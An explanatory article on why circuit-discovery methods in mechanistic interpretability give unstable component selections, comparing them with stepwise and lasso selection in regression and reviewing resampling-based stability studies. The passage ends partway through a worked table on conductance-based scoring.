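# Selection instability in circuit discovery, and resampling methods for reporting confidence in components

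## What is a circuit, and how do algorithms choose its components?

Circuit discovery is a set of techniques for finding the parts of a trained neural network that produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer how networks compute their outputs. The network is usually a language model, which predicts the next word of a text. The result is usually a circuit, a small subset of the model's internal parts that an algorithm picks out as responsible for the behaviour. This selection is often unstable. The same algorithm can return a noticeably different subset when run with somewhat different example texts, another random seed or another threshold. Statisticians face a similar problem when choosing variables for a regression, and they have developed ways to measure it by repeating the analysis on resampled data.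 How well those methods apply to circuit discovery depends on what the algorithms select from and how they select it.

### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. MLP blocks, which are small conventional neural networks, transform the numbers at each position separately. Both heads and MLP blocks add their output to a running sum called the residual stream, and every later part takes its input from it.

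Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to any part of the model is a sum of terms, one from each earlier part. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLP blocks, and the model's input and output. An edge connects one node's output to another node's input. The components that a circuit includes or leaves out can be either nodes or edges.

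GPT-2 small, the model that most circuit research uses, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. Of these, 31,320 enter attention heads, since each head has three separate inputs (the query, key and value), while 1,014 enter MLP blocks and 157 enter the output. Any subset of the edges is a candidate circuit, so there are 2 to the power of 32,491 candidates, a number with 9,781 digits. Every practical method therefore has to choose a circuit without testing them all.

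### Prompt pairs, patching and ablation

The standard test behaviour is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored GPT-2 small by its logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. They traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads through a long series of hand-designed experiments.

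Experiments of this kind need a pair of prompts, a clean prompt and a corrupted version that lacks the information the task requires. For the sentence above, the corrupted version could be "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". It is still grammatical, but no name repeats, so it no longer has a single right answer. Hanna and colleagues replace only the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely.

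In activation patching, the researcher first runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores each component's activation (its output). The researcher then runs the model on the clean prompt, replacing one component's activation with its stored corrupted value and letting the rest of the computation proceed as normal. The change in the logit difference measures that component's effect. When Wang and colleagues patched the direct route from head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) to the output, the logit difference dropped sharply. The same happened with heads 9.6 and 10.0, and further tests indicated that all three heads copy the right name into the prediction. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the difference, which means that these heads normally weaken the model's preference for the right name.

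Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with the value from a corrupted prompt, an average over many prompts, or zero. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, possibly because later parts of the model depend on the average level of an activation, and used averages over three-name prompts. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) argues that averages and corrupted values leave much of the original information in place, so only zeros test whether a circuit can do the task by itself. Neither argument is conclusive, and the same circuit can look good under one kind of ablation and poor under another.

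Ablating everything outside a circuit yields its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Hanna and colleagues compute it as

(m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score, b is the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ is the full model's score on corrupted ones. For IOI they measured b = 3.80 and b′ = 0.03, so a circuit that reaches a logit difference of 3.0 has a faithfulness of 0.79. The figure can exceed 1, since leaving out heads like 10.7 may lift the circuit above the full model. It also depends on which connections the test leaves intact. A strict test keeps only the selected edges. A looser one keeps every outgoing edge of any node from which a selected edge starts, and Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that this looser test inflated apparent accuracy by up to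 85 percentage points.

### Scoring and selecting

Most discovery methods estimate how much each component matters, then use the estimates to keep or drop components. The methods differ in how closely they interleave these two stages, and the differences determine where chance and the analyst's choices affect the result.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) automated the hand search with a greedy method called ACDC. ACDC starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces each edge's value with its value from the corrupted prompt. It then measures the change in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the reduced model's next-token probabilities are from the full model's. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ,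 ACDC deletes the edge permanently, so all later tests run on a graph without that edge.

The data affect the circuit through the divergence, which is averaged over prompt pairs. The IOI experiments used 50 pairs, all from one template. The threshold τ controls the circuit's size. At τ = 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. At τ = 0.00398, it kept 443 of 32,923 edges (this version of the graph adds three internal edges per head), and the resulting circuit included heads that the manual analysis had not found.

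The order in which ACDC visits edges affects which ones it keeps, because each test depends on earlier deletions. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough for the task, deleting the first one visited does no harm. The other then becomes indispensable and stays, so reversing the order would change which edge survives. Wang and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in GPT-2 small, where backup heads copy the right name only once the usual heads are removed. Conmy and colleagues treat the order as a setting of the algorithm. ACDC makes no random draws, so a random seed matters only for how the researcher samples the prompts.

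**EAP.** ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the tests with an estimate that covers all edges at once. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, takes two forward passes (one clean, one corrupted) and one backward pass. The backward pass supplies gradients, the rates at which the output metric responds to small changes inside the model. For an edge from node u to node v the score is

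score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · g(v)

where u and u′ stand for the node's clean and corrupted outputs, and g(v) is the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input. This is a straight-line approximation to what patching the edge would do. EAP averages the absolute scores over the prompt pairs, sorts the edges and keeps the top k.

EAP does not depend on visiting order, because it scores every edge with the rest of the model intact. The data affect the scores through the average, and k replaces the threshold. The scores only roughly approximate true patching effects. When Syed and colleagues tested EAP on completing Python documentation in a four-layer model, the scores accounted for only 27% of the variance in those effects. Even so, EAP recovered circuits that had been found by hand better than ACDC did on two of their three tasks.

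**EAP-IG.** A gradient at a single point can mislead. If the metric is flat near the clean prompt but changes further along the way to the corrupted one, EAP assigns the edge a score near zero even though corrupting it would matter. EAP-IG, the method that Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over m points on a straight line between the two prompts' token representations:

score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · [g₁(v) + … + gₘ(v)] / m

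They use m = 5; with m = 1 the method is the same as EAP. They prefer to select edges greedily rather than simply take the n highest-scoring ones. The greedy algorithm starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. It then discards nodes that have no incoming or no outgoing edges.

These later steps can remove every edge from a circuit. In a subject-verb agreement task, the clean-up did this to circuits of 100 and 200 edges built from EAP scores. The other methods avoided this by ranking the edge from the input to the first MLP block highly. The outcome of EAP-IG therefore depends on the prompts, n, m and the build rule, and the last two are easy to overlook as choices.

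**Learned masks.** Another family of algorithms treats the selection as an optimisation problem. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) presents Edge Pruning, which gives every edge a mask z between 0 and 1. The edge carries z times its clean value plus (1 − z) times its corrupted value. Gradient descent adjusts all masks together to lower the KL divergence from the full model, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At each training step the algorithm adds random noise to the masks in a way that drives most of them close to 0 or 1. After training, the edges whose masks exceed a cutoff such as 0.5 form the circuit.

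The random seed affects this method's result even when the prompts stay fixed, because it determines the noise and the starting values of the masks. The thresholds are the sparsity target and the final cutoff. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the masks and tested the circuit on separate prompts, and they point out that earlier work used the same prompts to find and evaluate circuits. The method scales to CodeLlama-13B, a model with about 3.87 million edges, where it found a circuit of 1,041 edges for evaluating Boolean expressions.

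DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, learns masks for the model's individual weights as well as for its edges, and it sets whatever it removes to zero. Noise enters through two random draws per mask, and a mask counts as "on" when its noisy score exceeds 0.5. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026), a later application, gives the objective compactly as

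loss = fidelity + λc · completeness + λs · sparsity

The completeness term penalises a circuit if the rest of the model can still do the task. The analyst also has to choose the two weights, λc and λs.

### The pipeline as an estimator

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe circuit discovery in the language of statistics. Let e be a component, x a clean prompt, x_corr its corrupted partner and Y the output metric, for example the logit difference. The effect of e on this one pair is

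S(e, x, x_corr) = Y(clean run with e patched) − Y(clean run)

For a head that supports the right answer in IOI, S is negative, which is one reason why methods rank components by absolute value. The quantity of interest is the population mean μ(e), the average of S over all the prompt pairs that count as instances of the behaviour. Nobody can run all of them. The researcher has n pairs and computes the sample mean

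Ŝ(e) = (1/n) Σ S(e, x_i, x_corr,i)

and a selection rule A with settings Λ turns the sample means into a circuit:

C = A({Ŝ(e)}, Λ)

In this notation, the circuit C is a function of a random sample. A different sample of n pairs would give different values of Ŝ(e), with a standard error equal to the standard deviation of S across prompts divided by √n. A component whose score is far from the cutoff will stay on the same side of it. One whose score is within about a standard error of the cutoff could fall on either side, and the rule A would include or exclude it because of that small difference. The notation fits EAP and EAP-IG best. In ACDC, an edge's effect depends on earlier deletions, and mask learning produces no separate per-prompt scores. For those methods, it is better to treat C as a function of the whole dataset and the visiting order or seed.

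Bayat Makou and colleagues observe that, in practice, the main families of methods output a single circuit, and Méloux and colleagues note that researchers seldom attach uncertainty estimates to the result. A typical paper gives a list of components and a faithfulness score. A faithfulness of 0.85 means that the listed components reproduce most of the model's behaviour on the test prompts. The score does not measure whether a fresh sample of prompts would have led to the same list, or which components would have dropped out.

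### Measuring agreement between circuits

Answering that takes repeated runs and some measure of how well they agree. The most common one is the Jaccard index, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Some papers call it intersection over union, or IoU. A companion measure, the inclusion frequency, is the share of runs in which a given component is present. Take a toy graph with five edges and four runs that each keep three:

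| Edge | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Inclusion frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | in | in | in | in | 1.00 |
| b | in | in | out | in | 0.75 |
| c | in | out | in | in | 0.75 |
| d | out | in | in | out | 0.50 |
| e | out | out | out | out | 0.00 |

Runs 1 and 2 share edges a and b, and four edges appear in at least one of them, so their Jaccard index is 2/4 = 0.5. The average over all six pairs of runs is 0.58. This average measures how similar whole circuits are, so it doesn't show that edge a is selected reliably while edge d is selected about half the time. The index also falls faster than one might expect. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 80 edges have an index of 80/120, or 0.67.

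Two circuits can overlap by chance. If each consists of k edges drawn at random from the graph's E edges, they share k²/E edges on average, and their union has about 2k − k²/E. Dividing the first number by the second gives an expected Jaccard index of about k/(2E − k). For the toy graph this is 3/7, or 0.43 (the exact value is 0.46), so an observed index of 0.58 is not far above chance. For circuits of 300 edges in GPT-2 small, the expected index is 0.005.

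Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for two IOI circuits while penalising overlap between them. The circuits they found had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, with 96 in common, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Random circuits of those sizes would share about 46 edges, for an index of 1.9%. The observed overlap is small, but it is about twice the chance level and more than seven standard deviations above it. Chen, Jin and colleagues nevertheless describe it as close to chance. Hanna and colleagues use the exact version of this calculation, the hypergeometric test, to judge whether an overlap is significant.

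However, uniformly random edges are an easy baseline to beat, because some edges appear in a model's circuits for almost any task. When Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks, the edge overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15, and the node overlap was at least about 0.25. An edge-level index of 0.1 between two circuits for the same task would be far above chance by the formula, but no higher than the overlap between GPT-2 small's circuits for largely unrelated tasks.

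## Why do stepwise and lasso selection change with small changes in the data?

Regression predicts an outcome, y, as a weighted sum of explanatory variables. Its ordinary form, least squares, finds the weights (called coefficients) that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. A medical data set may have dozens of candidate variables and a genetic one thousands, and analysts usually want a short list of those that matter. The algorithms that select these variables are unstable in much the same way as circuit discovery, but in regression statisticians understand the reasons fairly well.

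Forward selection starts with an empty model. At each step it adds the variable that most improves the fit, and it stops when no remaining candidate passes a significance test. Backward elimination starts with all the candidates, drops the least significant one, refits the model, and repeats until every remaining variable is significant. Stepwise regression mixes the two kinds of step. According to *Variable selection* (Heinze, Wallisch and Dunkler, 2018), most statisticians prefer backward elimination, especially when the variables are correlated. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* (Sauerbrei, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2020) gives as one reason that it starts with a plausible model.

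The lasso replaces the sequence of tests with a penalty. It finds the coefficients β that minimise

Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ Σ |β|

where ŷ is the prediction, the first sum runs over the cases and the second over the variables. A larger λ pushes all coefficients towards zero. The push doesn't weaken as a coefficient gets smaller, so many coefficients end at exactly zero, and the variables with nonzero coefficients form the selection. Analysts usually set λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the data and measuring its prediction error on the rest.

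### An example with a near-copy

Suppose that y = x1 + noise, where the noise has variance 4. A second variable, x2, has no effect of its own, but its correlation with x1 is 0.95. Both variables have variance 1, and the sample has 50 cases. Forward selection first enters the variable with the stronger correlation with y. The population correlations are 0.45 for x1 and 0.42 for x2, so x1 should enter first.

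In a sample, the comparison depends on the scores z1 and z2, the averages of x1·y and x2·y over the 50 cases. Most of the noise affects both scores equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference z1 − z2 has

mean = 1 − 0.95 = 0.05

standard deviation = √(4 × 2 × (1 − 0.95) / 50) = 0.089

The mean is therefore only 0.56 standard deviations above zero. About 29% of a normal distribution with that mean lies below zero, so x2 enters first in roughly three samples out of ten.

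The later steps do not correct this, because x1 adds very little once x2 is in the model. Its test statistic is typically below 0.6, and significance at the 5% level requires about 2, so the search stops with x2 alone. Backward elimination also selects x2 in the same samples, because it drops the weaker of the two variables and keeps the one that fits better by itself. The lasso also adds the higher-scoring variable first as λ decreases from a large value, and with two candidates it never drops a variable it has added. In 29% of samples, therefore, no value of λ selects x1 alone.

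Adding data lowers the error rate slowly, and with 400 cases it is still about 6%. The correlation matters at least as much. With 50 cases, a correlation of 0.5 would lower the rate to 4%, while one of 0.99 would raise it to 40%. Prediction error is a poor way to detect the mistake, since using x2 in place of x1 raises the error variance only from 4.00 to 4.10.

If an analyst repeated the study many times and always kept exactly one of the two variables, x1 would have an inclusion frequency of 0.71 and x2 would have a frequency of 0.29. If x2 were a closer copy of x1, both frequencies would approach 0.5. Sauerbrei and colleagues warn that an analyst who looks at each frequency separately may judge neither variable important, even though every run includes one of them.

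### Keeping or dropping

The two scores in the example barely change from sample to sample relative to each other, yet the selected set can change completely. Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of instability and stabilization in model selection*, explained this by the form of the selection rule. Breiman called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the models it produces. When the variables are uncorrelated, each method simply applies a function to each least-squares coefficient. Subset selection (which includes the stepwise methods) keeps a coefficient or sets it to zero. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, shrinks all of them in proportion. Breiman's comparison did not include the lasso, but its function is easy to add. With a cutoff of 1, and a ridge penalty that halves every coefficient, the results are:

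| Rule | A coefficient of 0.99 becomes | A coefficient of 1.01 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Subset selection | 0 | 1.01 |
| Lasso | 0 | 0.01 |
| Ridge | 0.495 | 0.505 |

Small changes in the data can make the coefficients and predictions from subset selection jump, whereas the lasso's change smoothly. But the lasso's list of selected variables changes as abruptly as that of subset selection, and the list doesn't show whether a variable's coefficient is 0.01 or 10.

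Because an analyst has to estimate how many variables to keep, the chosen model can predict worse than the best model in the same series. Breiman measured the harm as this extra prediction error, called predictive loss. For M uncorrelated variables and a test set as large as the original sample, the expected loss grows in proportion to the cube root of M under subset selection, but stays bounded under ridge. In Breiman's simulation of 500 data sets, each with 60 cases and 30 correlated variables, the average loss was 10.5 for subset selection and 3.6 for ridge. For one of these data sets, Breiman left out each case in turn and reran the selection, which gave 60 six-variable models. They fitted the data about equally well, but their distances from the true model varied about ten times as much as their fit did.

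Perturbing the data, rerunning the selection and averaging the resulting predictors can stabilise an unstable procedure. When Breiman averaged over 30 runs that each left out 10 cases, the loss fell from 10.5 to 7.1. Averaging over 60 such runs brought it to 6.7, and averaging over 50 runs with fresh noise added to y brought it to 4.9. Breiman had used bootstrap samples for the same purpose in *Bagging Predictors* (1994). Ridge still did better in this simulation, but when only a few variables have large effects, even the best ridge model fits poorly.

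Averaging six-variable models from different runs generally gives a model with many more than six nonzero coefficients, because it includes every variable that any run selected. This matters more for circuits than for prediction, because a circuit paper reports a short list of components. Breiman's evidence supports averaging as a way to predict better, but it doesn't show that averaging finds a better short list.

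### When can the lasso find the right variables?

In the two-variable example the lasso's errors disappear as the sample grows. This is not always so. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, proved that the outcome depends on what they call the irrepresentable condition. Take an irrelevant variable and predict it by regression from the relevant ones. Multiply each coefficient in this regression by +1 or −1, according to the sign of that relevant variable's true effect on y, and add up the results. The total must lie strictly between −1 and 1, and this must hold for every irrelevant variable. In symbols,

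|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

where C₁₁ contains the correlations among the relevant variables, C₂₁ those between irrelevant and relevant ones, and β₁ the true nonzero coefficients. For a fixed set of variables, the condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select the right set with a probability that approaches 1. (The sufficient version requires the total to stay below 1 by some fixed margin.)

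The near-copy x2 satisfies the condition because its total is 0.95, so the errors at 50 cases are due to sample size. Zhao and Yu give a three-variable example in which more data do not help. They built an irrelevant variable, x3 = ⅔x1 + ⅔x2 + ⅓e, where e is independent noise, and generated 1,000 cases. When the true coefficients of x1 and x2 are 2 and 3, the total is 4/3 and the condition fails. The lasso selects x3 first and never drops it. When the coefficients are −2 and 3, the correlations among the predictors are the same, but the total is zero and a suitable λ gives the right answer.

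Zhao and Yu tested how often the condition holds by drawing 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of several problem sizes. It always held with one relevant variable out of eight, but it held only 34% of the time with four out of eight, about 1% with 16 out of 32, and never with 32 out of 64. Real data may not resemble random matrices, but nobody can check the condition directly on a real data set, because that requires knowing which variables are relevant. Zhao and Yu attribute the failure to the penalty, which shrinks the coefficients of the relevant variables so much that lasso also selects irrelevant variables correlated with them to compensate.

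In *Stability selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2010) show both problems in one dataset of 115 bacterial samples with 4,088 gene measurements each. They shuffled all but six of the genes across the samples, so that the shuffled genes could carry no information about the outcome. The lasso's results clearly separated three of the six intact genes from the shuffled ones, but not the other three. When they chose λ by cross-validation, the model included 14 shuffled genes.

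Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz (2026), in *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection*, used data on 144 breast-cancer patients and 70 genes, from which the lasso selected four. They then simulated 500 new data sets from a model that contained only those four genes, keeping the patients' gene measurements and λ fixed. The lasso selected exactly the same four genes in only three of the 500 data sets (0.6%). Because those genes made up the true model, this result shows a failure to recover it as well as instability. This is a strict criterion, since a single extra gene counts as a miss. Individual genes reappeared much more often, PRC1 in 78.4% of the data sets and QSCN6L1 in 48.6%.

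### Why standard errors come out too small

After selecting variables, analysts commonly fit an ordinary regression to them and report its standard errors. The standard error formula assumes that the analyst chose the variables before seeing the data. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) point out in *Valid post-selection inference* that a model chosen from the data is itself random, and that the formula doesn't account for this randomness.

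In the example, the reported standard error of x1's coefficient is about 0.28 when x1 is in the model. Across repeated samples, x1 has a coefficient near 1 in 71% of cases and drops out in the rest. If dropping out counts as a coefficient of zero, the standard deviation across samples is about 0.52, nearly twice the reported standard error. In the samples where x2 is selected instead, the output looks just as convincing, with a coefficient near 1 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 1.6. Nothing in the output indicates that x2 has no effect once x1 is taken into account.

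Whether that interval is wrong depends on what the coefficient means. If it means x2's effect in the full model, the true value is zero and the interval misses it. Berk and colleagues prefer another reading, in which each smaller model has its own coefficients and excluded predictors have none. Under this reading, x2's true coefficient as the only predictor is 0.95, and the interval covers it. The distinction matters in practice. In a body-fat data set that Heinze and colleagues analyse, the coefficient of weight is 0.42 when weight is the only predictor, but −0.29 once the model includes abdomen circumference.

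Several remedies address somewhat different questions. Berk and colleagues widen the intervals until they hold for every possible submodel at once. This protects against any method of selection, including informal judgement, but the intervals can become very wide when there are many candidates. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2016) derives the distribution of an estimate given that the lasso selected a particular model. The simplest remedy is to select variables on one part of the data and estimate their coefficients on the other. In the simulations of *Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models* (2026), this splitting came close to its nominal 90% coverage with about 300 or more cases. Schemet and colleagues repeated the selection inside each bootstrap sample, which generally brought coverage closer to the nominal level, but they do not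 prove that it always does.

Circuit researchers can split their data more easily than medical researchers because they can usually generate more prompts. Splitting removes the optimism that comes from selecting and testing on the same prompts, but it does not make the selection more stable. Similarly, a researcher who selects x2 cannot tell from an accurate interval for it that x1 would have been selected in most other samples.

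### How far does the analogy with circuits go?

The most direct parallel is between greedy pruning and backward elimination. ACDC treats two redundant edges much as backward elimination treats x1 and x2. But backward elimination compares all the remaining variables before it drops the weakest, whereas the order in which ACDC visits edges can determine which of two substitutes it keeps, even when the data favour one of them. ACDC's threshold also differs from a significance test because it does not account for the number of prompts.

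Top-k scoring, as in EAP, resembles univariable selection, which tests each variable separately and keeps those that pass. Both methods score each candidate once and rescore nothing after a choice. Heinze and colleagues advise against univariable selection in general, because a variable's effect alone can differ greatly from its effect alongside others. A univariable score ignores all other variables, so x1 and x2 both score highly and both get in, even though they are redundant. A patching score measures the effect of changing one component while all others remain intact. If either of two heads is enough for the task, patching one of them changes little, and top-k selection may leave out both. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a milder case of this.

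Sampling noise affects the two kinds of ranking in the same way, however. Suppose that two components' mean effects differ by Δ, and that the difference between their effects has standard deviation s across prompt pairs. With n pairs, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order is about

Φ(−Δ√n / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The regression example has Δ = 0.05 and s = 0.63, which gives 29% for n = 50. Two edges with the same Δ and s, measured in logits, would swap places just as often. The swap changes the circuit only if the cutoff lies between them, which makes instability most likely where many components have similar scores near rank k.

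Learned masks are the circuit discovery method most similar to the lasso, since both fit all candidates together under a penalty on size. The lasso's guarantees do not apply to them, because Zhao and Yu's theorem is for linear models and a transformer's output is not a linear function of its masks.

Circuit discovery differs from regression in two more basic ways. In regression, the outcome contains noise that the analyst cannot remove, and the analyst often cannot collect more data. A trained network is fixed, and if the computation is deterministic, the same prompt with the same intervention always gives the same output. The variation in results comes from the choice of prompts and from the discovery procedure. Using more prompts takes more computing time and reduces only the variation that comes from the choice of prompts.

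The fixed network also allows experiments that observational data do not. In patient data, two genes that nearly always rise and fall together are hard to tell apart because few cases separate them. In a network, a researcher can change one component and leave the other alone. If the test then shows that either component suffices, the redundancy is a property of the network, not a result of limited data. Choosing one of two interchangeable heads is therefore not a mistake, as choosing x2 is in the regression example, but a report that names only that head is incomplete.

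The other difference between regression and circuit discovery is in what counts as a correct selection. Zhao and Yu assume that irrelevant variables have coefficients of exactly zero, so the relevant ones form a definite set, called the true support. In a transformer, nearly every component adds something to the residual stream, and patching it will nearly always change the output slightly. By this definition, the true support of a behaviour in GPT-2 small would include nearly all 32,491 edges, and a false discovery in the usual sense, a selected component with no effect at all, would almost never occur.

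Regression has a milder form of this difficulty. Many applied statisticians doubt that a simple true model exists in fields like medicine. *The Sparsity and Bias of the Lasso Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* analyses the lasso assuming that the coefficients outside an ideal model are small but not necessarily zero. Berk and colleagues give the full model no special status and treat it only as a stock of available predictors. That position is hard to adopt for a network, because the full model produces the behaviour.

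For scoring methods, the set of components whose mean effect exceeds a stated cutoff is a workable substitute for the true support. This set is well defined once the researcher has fixed the prompts, the ablation and the metric, but it changes with the cutoff. If the effects decrease gradually, with no gap at the cutoff, some components will be too close to it to classify reliably with any practical number of prompts. Halving the width of the uncertain range around the cutoff takes four times as many prompts.

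## How much does a circuit change when the prompts are resampled or reworded?

The number of prompts needed to find a stable circuit depends on how much each edge's effect varies from one prompt to the next. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small by patching every edge on every prompt pair, with no gradient approximation. They used two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" and should continue with a number above 45. An edge's effect often had a standard deviation of about half its mean. The variation comes from edges mattering more for some prompts than for others, not from measurement error.

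Under EAP, the standard deviation of an edge's score often exceeded its mean. EAP's scores were generally smaller than the exact effects and varied less in absolute terms, but the means shrank more than the standard deviations. The ratio of standard deviation to mean matters for ranking, rather than the absolute variation, because multiplying every score by the same constant leaves the order unchanged.

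Méloux and colleagues conclude that finding a stable circuit from a finite sample is statistically precarious. The risk depends on the sample size because edges are selected by their average effects. Suppose two edges have mean effects that differ by 10%, and their effects vary independently across prompts. If each standard deviation is half the mean, a sample of 100 prompt pairs ranks the edges in the wrong order about 8% of the time. If each standard deviation equals the mean, the error rate rises to 24%, and reducing it to 8% takes 400 pairs. An analyst can therefore partly offset the extra variation under EAP by using more prompts, but it may take many more of them.

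### Resampled, new and paraphrased datasets

To see how this variation affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on three tasks: IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. They used GPT-2 small, Meta's newer Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They varied the analysis settings as well as the data.

They changed the data in three ways. They bootstrapped it by drawing 100 datasets with replacement from the original, generated new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrased the prompts. They did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts, which were too simple to reword. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

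| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement | Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
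| Mean | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one bootstrap value reaches that level, the one for GPT-2 small's agreement circuit, which consists of a single edge.

Taken at face value, the table suggests that resampling the same prompts changes a circuit far more than rewording them. Méloux and colleagues interpret it in roughly the same way, with individual edges fluctuating with sampling noise and the general mechanism somewhat more robust to changes in wording. The missing agreement results do not explain the difference, which is wider over the five rows that have all three values (means of 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80).

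Another possible explanation is the bootstrap itself. A bootstrap sample draws n prompts with replacement from a dataset of n, so the chance that it misses a particular prompt is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% for large n. It therefore contains only about 63% of the distinct original prompts, some of them repeated.

This looks like a loss of data, but it should hardly affect how much the circuits disagree with each other. If an edge's effect has standard deviation σ across prompts, its averages over two fresh datasets of size n differ by an amount with standard deviation

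σ √(2/n)

and the same formula holds, very nearly, for two bootstrap datasets. A bootstrap average does tend to lie further from the population mean than a fresh average would. However, half of its variance around that mean comes from the original dataset, and all the bootstrap datasets share that half. Repeated prompts might do more harm to a method that trains masks, but EAP-IG only averages scores.

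If the new datasets had the same size and composition as the original, the first two columns should be similar. They are not, which suggests that the datasets differed in some other way. The circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's, also suggests this. For the two Llama models on IOI, it was 66% and 69% under the bootstrap, but between 15% and 22% for new and paraphrased datasets. Méloux and colleagues take the high bootstrap error as a sign that circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data. But their single EAP-IG runs on IOI already had errors of 65% and 69% without any resampling, so resampling can't have caused the high error. Different prompts or dataset sizes might explain the gap between the bootstrap and the other datasets, but they do not report the sizes.

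The comparison between columns is therefore weak evidence about resampling versus rewording. The bootstrap column is still a useful estimate of how much the circuits depend on which prompts happened to be in the original dataset. Its low values partly reflect the small size of the circuits. The single runs on IOI gave Llama circuits of only seven edges. Two such circuits that differ in one edge have an index of 6/8, or 0.75, and the average index, near 0.39, means that about three of the seven edges differ. The index also varied widely between pairs of Llama circuits, with a standard deviation of 0.33.

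Méloux and colleagues also report that circuits are less stable in the larger models. On IOI, the difference is clear under the bootstrap (0.67 for GPT-2 small, 0.39 for Llama) but nearly disappears with new datasets (0.88 and 0.86). Two model families and a few very small circuits are not enough to establish a trend with model size.

### A score with less approximation error

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, avoided repeated prompts by subsampling. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a dataset of roughly 10,000, sampling each set without replacement. Any two sets share about 100 prompts, so they are close to independent. Each set gave one circuit, and the researchers computed the Jaccard index for each of the six pairs of circuits over a range of circuit sizes. They did this for the same three tasks in GPT-2 small,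 GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, and ran each sentence template separately.

Their aim was to test a new score, conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. Like EAP-IG, it moves the input in m small steps from one prompt of the pair to the other. Let u₀, u₁, …, uₘ be the output of node u at successive points on this path, and let gₖ be the gradient of the metric at point k with respect to the input of node v. The two scores for the edge from u to v are

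EAP-IG: (uₘ − u₀) · (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₘ₋₁) / m

CEAP: (u₁ − u₀) · g₀ + (u₂ − u₁) · g₁ + … + (uₘ − uₘ₋₁) · gₘ₋₁

EAP-IG gives each gradient the same weight, but u may change very little in one step and a lot in the next. CEAP weights each gradient by how much u changed in that step.

The difference can reverse a ranking. The table adapts an example from Wu and colleagues in which the output is the sum of two branches, A and B, and the input moves in three steps.

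| Step | Change in A | Gradient for A | Change in B | Gradient for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

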